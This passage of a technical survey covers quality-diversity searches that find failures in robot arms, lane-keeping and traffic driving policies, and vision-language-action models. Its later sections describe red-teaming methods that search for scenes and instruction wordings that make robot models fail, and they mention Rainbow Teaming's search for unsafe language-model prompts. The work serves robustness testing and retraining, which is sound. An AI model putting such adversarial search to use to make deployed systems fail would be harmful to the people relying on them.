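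The network's predictions never became very precise. Only 2 to 4% of scenarios landed in the exact cell it predicted, and the average miss was between 6 and 11 cells. The predictions were still good enough, because scenarios spread across the predicted archive were also spread across the real one.

Bhatt and colleagues tested two versions. One searches on predictions with CMA-MAE, a more recent quality-diversity algorithm. The other searches with a related algorithm that also uses the network's gradients, which indicate how small changes to a scenario would change the predictions. The table gives the QD-scores after 10,000 simulated scenarios. The first packaging archive sorts scenarios by the distance between boxes and by the highest probability the robot gave to a wrong box. The second sorts them by the length of the robot's path and by waiting time.

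| Method | Joystick task | Packaging, first archive | Packaging, second archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 9,647 | 62,377 | 13,856 |
| MAP-Elites | 11,758 | 67,731 | 18,435 |
| CMA-MAE | 17,972 | 87,400 | 15,612 |
| Surrogate | 21,043 | 112,962 | 18,734 |
| Surrogate with gradients | 21,400 | 106,875 | 19,262 |

On the joystick task, the surrogate versions scored about 80% higher than MAP-Elites. Roughly two thirds of that gain came from switching to CMA-MAE, and the surrogate itself added 17 to 19%. On the second packaging archive, the surrogate versions did not differ significantly from MAP-Elites, which could easily vary path lengths by moving the boxes slightly.

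The surrogate also saved time on the packaging task. On the joystick task, where simulation takes little compute, the extra computation made the surrogate versions slower to catch up with the other methods.

The surrogate versions also found joystick failures where MAP-Elites had found none, when the user was nearly perfect and the bottles were far apart. A designer who had only the MAP-Elites archive could have assumed those conditions were safe. Nikolaidis reports that the surrogate archive has no timeouts beyond a certain distance, however noisy the input, but the search may have missed some.

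### Failures on a physical arm

One of the packaging failures happened because the program was slow to infer which box the person was heading for. The person has just labelled box 1 and the robot has just stamped box 3, so the robot still has to stamp boxes 1 and 2, and box 2 is closer. The program plans to send the robot to box 2 if the person is heading for box 1 or 3, and to box 1 if the person is heading for box 2. It adds the probabilities for boxes 1 and 3, even though the person has already finished box 1, and the total is high enough that it sends the robot to box 2. The person also goes to box 2, so the robot has to travel all the way back to box 1.

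In another scenario, the robot inferred the goal correctly but the team was still slow. The straight path between two parts of the table brought the arm close to its joint limits, so it had to stop and plan a new route. Bhatt and colleagues chose the wrong-box probability as a descriptor partly to find such failures. Faulty inference had caused the earlier joystick failures, and this descriptor reserves cells for scenarios with correct inference.

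Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios with a real arm, while a user copied the simulated person's movements and a depth camera tracked the user's hand. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had also reproduced some of their scenarios with a real arm and joystick. These demonstrations are good evidence that the failures are not artefacts of the simulator, but they don't measure how often people would act this way. Bhatt and colleagues argue that a study with users acting freely would need very many participants, because the failures are rare.

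### Keeping scenarios possible

Nikolaidis describes scenario generation as a loop of four steps: choose the parameters, build the scene in a simulator, run it, and update the archive. Building the scene can easily go wrong, for example if a pot ends up where the robot can't reach it. The robot's failure would then be as uninformative as failing to solve a maze with a walled-off goal.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis avoided this by allowing only bottle positions within reach. That is harder on the packaging table, which has separate work areas. Another option is to use validity as the fitness. Nikolaidis and his collaborators did this when they generated levels for the video game *Super Mario*, scoring each level by the share of it that a planning program could complete. But then fitness can't measure failure, and the search still tries many impossible levels.

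The group now lets the search generate anything and repairs the result. For the packaging task, an optimisation program finds the smallest change to the boxes' positions that puts each box inside a work area with no overlaps. Repair moves any box outside the work areas to the nearest edge, so nothing keeps the search inside them. Bhatt and colleagues therefore subtract the size of the repair from the fitness. Without this penalty, none of the surrogate runs finished, because the search drifted to extreme positions where the network's predictions were badly wrong.

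Repair ensures that a scene is possible, but doesn't make it realistic. For richer scenes, Nikolaidis suggests searching over the inputs of a generative model trained on human-designed scenes, then repairing the output. His group has done this with kitchen layouts for the cooking game *Overcooked*. *HRIBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that work with people, filters out invalid episodes instead of repairing them.

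These checks assume that the simulator is correct. In the packaging task, the search found some boxes that caused failures only in simulation. The real arm could reach these boxes, but the simulated arm could not because of small errors in the file describing the arm. Bhatt and colleagues fixed these errors.

### The simulated person

The search can only find failures that the simulated person can cause. The simulated joystick user never changes their mind about which bottle they want, so the search can't find failures that depend on a change of mind. The simulated user also never pushes harder when the arm gets stuck, which makes the column failure look worse than it would with a real user. The simulated packaging worker heads for the chosen box whatever the robot does, so the search can't find out what happens when someone hesitates or steps aside for the arm.

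Adding parameters to the search does not always help. In another experiment, Bhatt and colleagues also let the search change the worker's speed and rationality, but limited both so that it could not cause delays simply by making the worker unrealistically slow or irrational. The failures fell into broadly the same categories as before, probably because of these limits. The surrogate also lost its advantage, as CMA-MAE alone scored about as well. They suspect that small changes in the worker's behaviour alter the outcome too much for the surrogate to predict.

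In a harder case that Nikolaidis describes, a robot and a person cook together, and the person is supposed to empty a pot of boiling water before the robot carries it to a distant stove. One day the person gets distracted and forgets, and the robot drops the pot because it is too heavy to hold at arm's length. A search could find this failure only if its designers had made the simulated person able to forget.

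He, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier*, searched over the person's movements more freely. Their robot arm scratches an itch for a seated person, and only the person knows where the itch is. The robot succeeded nearly every time with the simulated person it had trained with. He and colleagues then trained new simulated people, with policies $\pi_H'$, to make the robot do badly while still moving naturally:

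$$\max_{\pi_H'} \left[ -R(\pi_R, \pi_H') - \lambda\, D(\pi_H' \,\|\, \pi_H) \right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward the robot's policy $\pi_R$ earns with the new person, and $D$ measures how far that person's movements depart from those of the original simulated person $\pi_H$. When $\lambda$ is zero, the new person acts only to make the robot fail, while a large $\lambda$ keeps their movements close to the original. Repeating the search for many values of $\lambda$ shows how badly the robot can do at each level of naturalness. The robot often failed even when the person's movements were fairly natural.

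He and colleagues checked these results in virtual reality with eight new users and one expert, who tried to make the robot fail. At the same level of naturalness, the search had found movements that made the robot perform worse than any of these people's movements did. Another 15 people judged the search's movements to be about as close to the original as the real users' movements. But "natural" here means similar to one simulated person, and He and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is only as good as that model.

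## Lane-keeping and traffic scenarios for self-driving cars

A simulated driving test can vary the road, the traffic on it, or both. DeepHyperion generates empty roads for a network that steers a car, and sorts them by their shape and by how the car drives on them. CaDRE keeps the road fixed and changes the path of one other car in recorded traffic. Failures are harder to interpret in CaDRE's tests because the other car may be at fault, whereas a car that leaves its lane on an empty road has usually steered badly.

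### Roads for a lane-keeping network

*DeepHyperion* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) used MAP-Elites to test a network that predicts a steering angle from a car's camera images. The researchers trained the network in the driving simulator BeamNG to copy the built-in autopilot at speeds of up to 15 miles per hour. The autopilot knows the exact shape of the road.

DeepHyperion stores each road as a list of points along its centre line and joins them with a smooth curve. The initial random roads have ten points, spaced 25 metres apart. A mutation moves points slightly, and DeepHyperion repeats the mutation if the new road crosses itself, leaves a fixed square or ends where it began. Every road is flat, with two lanes, clear weather and no other traffic.

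Fitness depends on how far the car strays. If $d_t$ is the distance between the car's centre and the centre of its lane at time $t$, and $w$ is the width of the lane, then

$$f = \max_t \left( d_t - \frac{w}{2} \right)$$

In a lane 4 metres wide, a car that strays 1.7 metres from the centre scores −0.3, and one that strays 2.5 metres has left the lane and scores 0.5. (Zohdinasab and colleagues use the opposite sign and minimise the score.) A follow-up by Zohdinasab, Riccio and colleagues (2021), *Efficient and Effective Feature Space Exploration for Testing Deep Learning Systems*, capped this score at 0.1. The aim was to find as many different failures as possible, and without the cap the search would keep replacing failing roads with more extreme versions of the same failure. The archive therefore doesn't show how bad the worst failure in a cell is.

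### Choosing and checking the axes

To choose the descriptors, the four researchers looked at top-down drawings of 40 random roads, with two people rating each road. They named the features that seemed important and scored them from 0 to 5. They settled on smoothness (how gentle the turns are), complexity (how many turns there are) and orientation (how many compass directions the road covers). The two ratings of a road were within one point of each other in 88 to 96% of cases, depending on the feature. After meeting to resolve disagreements, they rated another 400 roads.

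They then looked for a formula to measure each feature and kept the one whose values correlated best with the human ratings. They measured smoothness by the radius of the sharpest turn (correlation 0.58), complexity by the number of changes of direction above 5 degrees (0.63), and orientation by the number of 10-degree sectors the road covers (0.66). They dropped smoothness for handwritten digits, their other test case, because the raters agreed on only 66% of images and the best formula had a correlation of 0.05.

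The check shows that a formula roughly matches what people see in a road, but not that the feature is related to failures. It didn't cover the two descriptors of the car's behaviour, average distance from the lane centre and variation in steering angle, which came from earlier work on driving quality.

The follow-up replaced the radius of the sharpest turn with its inverse. The radius varies widely among gentle roads, which rarely cause trouble, so it was less useful for telling sharp turns apart.

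### How many failures the road search found

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested five pairs of descriptors, with up to 25 bands per descriptor and ten 10-hour runs for each pair. They compared DeepHyperion with DeepJanus, an evolutionary search for pairs of similar roads where the car fails on one and handles the other. DeepJanus also rewards diversity but does not use a grid.

DeepHyperion found failures in at least 10.5 cells on average for every pair of descriptors. It did best on the map that combines the two behaviour descriptors, where it found failures in 53.4 cells, compared with about 5 for DeepJanus. In total, DeepHyperion found between 140 and 213 failing roads, while DeepJanus found 5.

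Much of this gap probably comes from how the researchers counted, because DeepJanus returns only a small part of what it generates. In the follow-up, Zohdinasab and colleagues also counted every road DeepJanus had tried. By that count, it found about as many failing cells as an improved DeepHyperion on two of three maps and clearly fewer on the third. The improved DeepHyperion more often mutates elites whose earlier mutants were added to the archive. AsFault, a single-objective search for roads that make the car leave its lane, found almost no failures, but it may be better suited to longer roads and higher speeds.

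The failing cells also represent fewer than 53 kinds of failure. Zohdinasab and colleagues calculated the share of generated roads in each cell that made the car fail, and marked the cells where this share was reliably high. The behaviour map had one clear region of such cells, where the car drove close to the edge of the lane and kept changing its steering. A second map had one region, where the car drove close to the edge on roads with a very sharp turn. The map that used only the number and sharpness of turns had no such region.

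They suggest that behaviour descriptors may be better at describing the conditions for failure. But a car that drives near the edge on average is likely to cross it, so its average position partly measures the same thing as the fitness function. Developers can learn more from the sharp turn.

The search also helped check the training data. On the map of lane position against number of turns, the improved DeepHyperion found failures in about 11 cells that no training road had reached. It also found failures in another 9 or 10 cells where the training roads had caused none, so a cell with no known failures can still contain roads that cause them.

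In *Focused Test Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), the same group let the tester choose a cell and searched for many different failing roads in it, using a surrogate model to skip unpromising simulations. This produced up to 60 times as many failures in the chosen cells as the baseline. Retraining the driving system on these failures improved its driving without significant losses elsewhere. Other researchers have adopted the maps for evaluation. The *SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* used them to compare the variety of failures that competing road generators caused in BeamNG's own driving agent and in a trained network.

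### One changed car in recorded traffic

*CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) takes three 15-second scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving, and changes the path of one nearby car at a time. The scenes are a turn across traffic, a high-speed lane change and a U-turn. CaDRE first works out the steering and acceleration that would reproduce the car's recorded path. It then adds a limited change to both at every time step and drives the car from its original starting point.

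The tested car follows its recorded route but brakes hard and steers away if another vehicle comes within 5 metres and within 45 degrees of straight ahead. The search treats this driving policy as a black box, so a tester could substitute another one.

Fitness is 1 if the changed car hits the tested car and 0 if it hits any other vehicle. Otherwise it is $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance between the changed car and the tested car. The three descriptors are the average amount of extra steering, the time of impact and the angle of impact. They give a grid of 10 × 20 × 20 = 4,000 cells. The simulator is a lightweight program built for the purpose.

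CaDRE uses CMA-ME, the variant of MAP-Elites that Fontaine and Nikolaidis also tried on the joystick task, with one change. When the search stops improving, it restarts from an elite with many empty cells around it. In the lane-change scene, this restart rule raised the QD-score by 33% for one of the five changed cars, but lowered it for another at both settings tested.

The baselines were random sampling, the optimiser CMA-ES and three methods based on reinforcement learning (GOOSE, REINFORCE and SVPG, which explicitly encourages varied solutions). All methods had the same number of samples. The table gives coverage and QD-score, averaged over the five changed cars in each scene.

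| Method | Turn across traffic | Lane change | U-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 14.0%; 285 | 16.2%; 209 | 18.8%; 320 |
| GOOSE | 27.9%; 429 | 25.7%; 443 | 14.1%; 325 |
| CMA-ES | 18.2%; 489 | 16.3%; 347 | 22.8%; 502 |
| REINFORCE | 21.0%; 551 | 24.3%; 472 | 28.6%; 731 |
| SVPG | 21.9%; 553 | 26.5%; 437 | 29.0%; 665 |
| CaDRE | 56.5%; 1,884 | 54.1%; 1,375 | 54.2%; 1,699 |

CaDRE covered about twice as many cells as the best baseline in each scene. Coverage includes near misses, but the scores allow a rough estimate of the number of collisions. If $d$ is the distance between the centres of the cars, two cars that miss each other are at least about 2 metres apart, so a miss scores at most $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$. A QD-score of 1,375 in the lane-change scene would then require collisions in at least about 1,200 of the 4,000 cells.

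It is much less clear how many faults these collisions represent, because the descriptors record how the other car moved and where it hit, but not what the tested car did wrong. *SPHINX* (2026) makes this point about driving tests in general. One collision may come from recognising another car too late and another from overconfident acceleration, so varied scenes don't necessarily match what the driving policy has to learn. In CaDRE, many cells could share one fault, because the tested driver doesn't react to anything more than 5 metres away. A car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only if it is travelling below about 30 km/h.

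Studies also measure diversity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, lists several measures, including the number of failure types, the number of clusters, and variation in collision angles and speeds. Some searches don't use a grid and instead include diversity in the fitness function. *From Particles to Perils* (2026), which includes tests of the open-source driving system Autoware, describes a search that rewards a scenario for causing a safety violation and for its average distance from the others in its generation.

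### Crashes that no driver could avoid

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres per second) when another car pulls out and stops across its lane. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the self-driving car needs $15^2 / (2 \times 7) \approx 16$ metres to stop, or about 24 metres with a reaction time of half a second. A crash shows a defect if the other car pulls out 30 metres ahead, but no driver could have prevented one if it pulls out 10 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve.

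CaDRE gives a crash a fitness of 1 whether or not the tested car could have avoided it, so unavoidable crashes can fill cells in its archive. Walled-off mazes cause a similar problem in a search that ignores regret. Crashes in the early-impact cells are the most suspect, because the tested car has the least time to react.

*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) generated scenes that caused trouble for several driving policies, and interpreted this as a universal challenge rather than a flaw in one policy. Unavoidable crashes would produce the same result, so testing several policies doesn't rule them out if every policy crashes.

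A tester can check that a crash was avoidable by running a second driver, called a reference driver, through the same scene and keeping the crash only if that driver avoids it. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses a quality-diversity search to produce dangerous manoeuvres by another vehicle, aimed at the weaknesses of one particular planner. Instead of running a reference driver, the method calculates a safe path for the tested car in each scene and rejects the scene if there is none. The safe path also serves as the correct answer when the planner is retrained. DeepHyperion could use the BeamNG autopilot as a reference driver. This would be useful because DeepHyperion's rules for valid roads do not check whether a car can get round every turn.

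A weak reference driver makes the tester discard real defects, as a weak second agent does in an estimate of regret. If the escape calculation uses the other car's whole future path, it will keep scenes that no driver with ordinary foresight could have survived. Both versions also discard unavoidable crashes that the tested car made worse. In the 10-metre example, a car that brakes instantly hits the obstacle at about 33 km/h, while one that never brakes hits it at 54 km/h.

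Feasibility rules take less compute, because many of them can reject a scenario before anyone simulates it. But they exclude scenarios their designers did not allow for. DeepHyperion's ban on roads that cross themselves excludes looping ramps. CaDRE's zero score for hitting a third vehicle steers the search away from pile-ups that start between two other cars. Rules can also be too loose. CaDRE has none about lanes or barriers, so a car whose path it has changed might drive through a barrier to reach its target. Huang and colleagues suggest removing such scenes afterwards. In *EvoDrive*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue that handcrafted rules for balancing danger against realism confine the search to patterns people already know.

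Staying near recorded traffic mainly makes the scenarios more realistic. The cars start where real cars were, at real speeds, so the search can't add a car that was absent from the recording. In the turn across traffic, CaDRE struggled to find early head-on crashes because no other car started near the front of the tested car. The limits on the changes are also generous, since the extra steering can reach 22.5 degrees, as much as the tested car uses in an emergency swerve. The steering descriptor lets a tester pick out the crashes that needed little change. But even a small swerve by a car in the next lane can leave the tested car no time to react, so a realistic crash may still be unavoidable.

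### From the simulator to the road

The experiments in the DeepHyperion and CaDRE papers took place entirely in simulation. Fontaine and Nikolaidis could recreate their failures with a real robot arm and bottles, but a car crash is much harder to stage safely. The driving experiments show that the tested drivers fail under the simulators' rules, but not whether or how often a real car would fail in the same way.

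Checking a failure in a second simulator is cheaper than checking it on a real road. A failure that appears in only one simulator may be an artefact of that simulator, though two simulators can have the same flaw. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) combines simulators to test lane keeping and, like DeepHyperion, sorts roads by number of turns and curvature. In one example map, 412 roads fill 48 cells, and 13 of those cells contain failures.

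*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) turns records of failures on real roads into simulator tests. It applied these tests to IDM, a simple rule for following other vehicles. IDM avoided head-on collisions, but it braked too early, often hit traffic cones in work zones and crashed sideways when moving laterally. The records make the tests more relevant, but IDM's failures are still simulated. To show that simulated failures predict real ones, researchers would need to run the same driving system in simulation and on real roads, and record how often each type of failure occurs in each.

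## Robot foundation models: environments sorted by the model's own activations

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that controls a robot using camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the bowl next to the plate". Developers usually start with a network pretrained on images and text from the internet, then train it further on recorded robot demonstrations. One network can then carry out many tasks, which is why people also call it a robot foundation model. These models do well in scenes like those they trained on, but often fail when someone moves an object, changes the lighting or shifts the camera.

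People chose the descriptors in the robot-arm and driving searches. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead takes them from the tested model's activations, the numbers its internal layers compute as it processes an image. The paper's method, Q-DEG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Environment Generation), searches for varied scenes in which a vision-language-action (VLA) model often fails, then trains the model on its own successes in those scenes.

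### From 25 numbers to a scored scene

Q-DEG uses 25 numbers to describe a scene. Fifteen set the camera's position and angle, the position of the light, the background colour of the table and the colour of reflections. The other ten place the objects on the table. The instruction stays fixed.

Moving the objects can make the instruction inaccurate. If the task is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and the search puts the two far apart, no bowl fits the description. Q-DEG then moves them back together with the same kind of minimal repair that Bhatt and colleagues used for their packaging task, and subtracts the size of the repair from the score that guides its search.

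The model then attempts the task four times. The scene's fitness is the share of these attempts, or rollouts, that fail, except that it is 0 if all four fail. Fitness is therefore 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A scene where every rollout fails scores 0 because Zhao and colleagues want scenes at the edge of what the model can do, and they need at least one success per scene to use as training data.

Q-DEG computes its descriptor from the last hidden layer before the part of the network that produces actions, at the first step of each rollout. Depending on the model, this layer gives 1,024 to 4,096 numbers, far too many dimensions for a grid. To reduce them, Q-DEG runs the model for one step in 32 sample scenes per task before the search and applies principal component analysis to the activations. It keeps the two directions in which the activations vary most and divides the plane they span into 100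 × 100 cells.

### CMA-ES and the rising threshold

MAP-Elites would mutate stored scenes at random. Q-DEG instead proposes scenes with CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy), the optimiser that served as a baseline in the joystick and driving studies. CMA-ES keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over the 25 numbers. In each round it samples a batch of scenes, eight in this case, and ranks them by score. The new centre of the distribution is a weighted average of the best ones:

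$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the $i$-th best scene and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. If the two best scenes have the light at heights of 1.0 and 1.4 metres, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the new centre has it at 1.12 metres. As *EvoGrad* (2025) describes, CMA-ES also adapts the spread and shape of its sampling distribution. For example, it can learn that moving the bowl and lowering the light together raises the score.

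With the failure rate as the score, CMA-ES would settle on one kind of scene. Rewarding only an improvement on the best scene in a cell would cause a different problem: because fitness has just four possible values, many candidates would tie and CMA-ES would have little to go on. Q-DEG therefore uses the rule from CMA-MAE, the algorithm that did well on the packaging task. Each cell has a threshold $t$, which starts at 0. A scene with fitness $f$ earns a score of $f - t$, and the threshold then rises a little:

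$$t \leftarrow (1 - \alpha)\, t + \alpha \max(f, t)$$

Q-DEG sets $\alpha$ to 0.1. Suppose three scenes land in the same cell and need no repair:

| Scene | Fitness | Threshold before | Score for CMA-ES | Threshold after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.675 | 0.143 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.143 | 0.357 | 0.178 |

If scenes were rewarded only for improving on the best one, scene 2 would have earned 0 and scene 3 would have earned −0.25. After 20 scenes with a fitness of 0.75, the threshold reaches about 0.66, so another such scene earns only 0.09. A scene that fails once in four attempts but lands in an empty cell earns 0.25, so CMA-ES gradually moves elsewhere. The value of $\alpha$ controls how quickly this happens. At $\alpha = 0$ the threshold never rises and the search is ordinary CMA-ES, while at $\alpha = 1$ the threshold jumps to the best fitness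 in the cell.

When no scene in a batch has a positive score, Q-DEG picks a filled cell and restarts CMA-ES from the scene with the highest failure rate in that cell.

In the main experiments, each method had 3,200 rollouts, enough for 800 scenes, which can fill at most 8% of a 10,000-cell archive. A cell's threshold has no effect until a second scene lands in that cell, so the thresholds mattered only where the search kept returning to the same small regions. Zhao and colleagues did not test the thresholds and the restarts separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

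### Random scenes, failure-only search and Q-DEG

Zhao and colleagues tested three VLA models, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on the ten simulated pick-and-place tasks in the LIBERO-Spatial benchmark. All three succeed on the standard versions more than 96% of the time. One baseline randomly sampled scenes close to the standard ones. The other used CMA-ES to maximise the failure rate alone, with the same rule for scenes where every rollout fails. Both baselines used the same 25 numbers and the same repair.

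Zhao and colleagues counted the scenes where the model failed at least once and succeeded at least once. Every method found hundreds, though random sampling found few for the two stronger models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5. CMA-ES found about as many as Q-DEG on two of the models, but its scenes clustered around a few configurations. On π0.5, the hardest model to make fail, Q-DEG also found more such scenes than CMA-ES. They attribute this to stepping stones, which is plausible, but they did not check by tracing the ancestry of the scenes.

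The diversity measure compares pictures of the scenes using DINOv2, a separate image-recognition network. Q-DEG's scenes were the most varied by this measure for all three models. The pictures show each scene at the start, so the result is good evidence that the scenes look different but gives little evidence about whether the robot fails in different ways.

### Training on the model's own successes

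For each scene with both failures and successes, Q-DEG keeps the shortest successful rollout. It trains the model to imitate these rollouts, along with 10% of the original training data to limit forgetting. Zhao and colleagues did the same with the baselines' scenes, and held back 20% of each method's scenes for testing. The table gives the average success rate over four test sets: the standard tasks and the scenes held back from each of the three methods.

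| Model | Before training | Random scenes | CMA-ES | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52% | 49% | 46% | 56% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61% | 70% | 65% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 67% | 69% | 79% | 81% |

Q-DEG had the best average on every model, but the gains varied a lot. The largest was for π0.5 on Q-DEG's own test scenes, where success rose from 38% to 82%. On the equivalent scenes for π0-FAST, success rose only from 55% to 56%. Q-DEG's average lead over CMA-ES on π0.5 is less than two points, and the paper gives no error bars for these figures.

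All the training caused some forgetting. π0-FAST fell from 97% on the standard tasks to 90% after Q-DEG training and to 69% after training on random scenes.

An appendix adds a baseline that samples scenes uniformly from the whole valid range instead of close to the standard scenes. Zhao and colleagues trained only π0.5 on these scenes, because the baseline produced too few usable ones for the other two models. Averaged over the same four test sets, that version of π0.5 scores about 76%, which is better than training on random scenes near the standard ones but five points below Q-DEG. For a strong model, much of the benefit may therefore come simply from using scenes farther from the training data.

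The last experiment used a real Kinova arm with π0.5. The robot had to reach either the bowl in the centre of the table or the bowl next to the plate. A trial succeeded if the gripper got to the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes. Zhao and colleagues built simulated copies of both tasks, trained a base model on 40 simulated demonstrations of each, and gave every search method 832 rollouts. For a fair comparison, they also gave the base model the same amount of extra training on the original demonstrations. They then tested each version in 20 real trials per task.

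The version trained with Q-DEG moved to the correct bowl more consistently than the others, which often ended up in the same wrong places. On the second task, the base model frequently went to an empty part of the table to the upper right of the bowl, while the CMA-ES version often stopped to the bowl's lower right. Zhao and colleagues think these versions had overfitted to spatial patterns in their training data. The test covered only two simple reaching tasks, but it used a physical arm, while the search used a simulator.

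### When all four rollouts fail

Q-DEG scores a scene 0 when every rollout fails, because the scene may be impossible. A single success by the tested model proves that it isn't, so Q-DEG doesn't need a second agent as a reference. The repair step alone can't ensure that a scene is possible, because it corrects only the positions of the objects.

The drawback is that four rollouts cannot reliably separate a scene where the model nearly always fails from one where it always fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, all four rollouts fail with probability $p^4$. The average fitness over many repeats is then $p - p^4$:

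| True failure rate | Chance that all four fail | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 6% | 0.44 |
| 0.63 | 16% | 0.47 |
| 0.75 | 32% | 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 66% | 0.24 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 0 |

A scene where the model fails 90% of the time therefore scores 0 about two times in three. Its average score is about the same as that of a scene where the model fails 25% of the time. The rule steers the search toward scenes where the model fails about 63% of the time. With 20 rollouts per scene, the 90% scene would score 0 only 12% of the time, but the same total number of rollouts would cover a fifth as many scenes.

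Scenes where the model always fails never get a positive score. The algorithm, as Zhao and colleagues write it, still puts such a scene in a cell, but with the same fitness as a scene the model always solves. The search also doesn't count it as a finding or use it for training. This excludes some of the failures a tester would most want to know about, such as a model always reaching for the wrong object. The base model's tendency to go to the empty part of the table is a similar failure. If it had done so in all four rollouts of a simulated scene, that scene would have scored 0.

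The uniform baseline gives a rough idea of how much the rule leaves out. In up to 800 scenes per run, it found about 179 where π0.5 both failed and succeeded, but none for π0-FAST, which failed consistently. The sampling did not depend on the model, so probably at least a fifth of the scenes where π0-FAST failed were solvable. A tester could find these by running other models, or having a person control the robot remotely, on every scene where all four rollouts fail.

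Other work suggests that consistent failures can be real defects. In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a hazardous or fragile object near the path of the robot's gripper and adjusted its position until the robot did something unsafe. They checked that the original task was still possible. In some of these scenes, all six models tested were drawn to the added object and almost never finished the task. Q-DEG would have given most of those scenes a fitness of 0.

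### What the first step leaves out

Because the descriptors come from the model's activations, nobody has to guess beforehand which features matter. A change in lighting that strongly affects the model will move a scene to a different cell, even if a designer would have ignored it. The descriptor also takes little compute because it is available after a single step. Q-DEG still runs all four rollouts for every scene, but a later version could use the descriptor to skip scenes in cells it has already searched thoroughly.

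The activations at the first step come before the robot has done anything wrong. Two scenes may produce nearly the same activations and land in the same cell, although the robot drops the bowl in one and picks up the wrong bowl in the other. Changing the table colour might also spread scenes across many cells when the robot makes the same mistake in all of them. DeepHyperion's lane-position and steering descriptors came from the whole drive, so they could at least partly reflect how the car failed.

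The two principal components account for only about half the variation in activations across the sample scenes, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the rest may contain information relevant to the task. The components capture the largest variation, which may have little to do with failure. They also have no obvious meaning to a person, so someone still has to look at the scenes in a region of the archive to work out what they have in common.

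### Varying the instruction instead

Several of the same researchers had already built a companion method, Q-DIG (Quality Diversity for Diverse Instruction Generation), which keeps the scene fixed and changes the wording of the instruction (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026, *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies*). For example, a robot could push a drink can when asked plainly but missed it when the request used stiff, formal vocabulary.

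Q-DIG's archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording, such as casual speech, rare or technical words, long-winded phrasing and unnecessary step-by-step detail. The idea of sorting by style comes from Rainbow Teaming, a quality-diversity search for prompts that make language models respond unsafely. Q-DIG takes an instruction from the archive and has a vision-language model write new versions of it in a target style, using a picture of the scene. The robot model attempts the task with each version, and a judge model classifies the version's actual style, which determines the cell it competes for.

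If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, the fitness is $p(1 - p)$. This is highest, at 0.25, when the robot succeeds half the time, and 0 when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose this fitness to avoid instructions so strange that they no longer describe the task. Unlike Q-DEG's fitness, it falls gradually as failure becomes more certain, but the search still cannot record an instruction that always fails. One instruction for pushing the can succeeded in 4 of 10 trials in simulation and in none of 10 on a real arm. If the search had run on the real arm, that instruction would have scored 0.

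Srikanth and colleagues compared Q-DIG with simple rephrasing by a language model and with Embodied Red Teaming (ERT), which shows a model the instructions that have failed so far and asks for more. On one benchmark, Q-DIG covered 97% of the styles, against 36% for rephrasing and 33% for ERT. This isn't surprising, because only Q-DIG aimed at those styles. Five came from earlier work, and the researchers added three after looking at instructions that had caused failures. The methods scored similarly on a measure based on overlapping words, but Q-DIG scored better on one based on meaning. In a study, 40 participants ranked its instructions as the most natural.

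Training on the instructions gave mixed results. The table shows average success on the original instructions and on reworded ones that the models had not trained on.

| Model | Before training | Rephrasing | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9% | 55.8% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| π0.5 | 76.8% | 82.6% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9% | 42.5% | 36.8% | 49.4% |

ERT did better than Q-DIG on OpenVLA-OFT despite covering a third as many styles, and the three methods tied on π0.5. On a second benchmark, plain rephrasing did best. Covering more of the chosen styles did not reliably lead to a better repair. On the real robot arm, Q-DIG training raised success with the worst instruction from 0 to 7 out of 10.

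Srikanth and colleagues did not use LIBERO-Spatial, the benchmark in the Q-DEG study, because models could solve its tasks from the images alone. Each task has its own starting arrangement of objects, which a model can recognise without using the instruction. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model followed the same memorised path even when the instruction was nonsense. Some of the failures in the Q-DEG study may therefore come from a model that recognises a familiar image and ignores the instruction. Keeping the instruction true, as the repair step does, would not help such a model. If it repeated the same wrong movement in every rollout, the scene would score 0.

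Tong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Linguistic Fragility in Vision-Language-Action Models via Diversity-Aware Red Teaming*, also vary the instruction, but they train a generator to write it. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make such a generator repeat a few wordings that cause failures, so they designed their training method to produce varied instructions that still make the model fail in a simulator. In tests of π0 and OpenVLA across several benchmarks, the generated instructions cut the average success rate from 93.33% to 5.85%.

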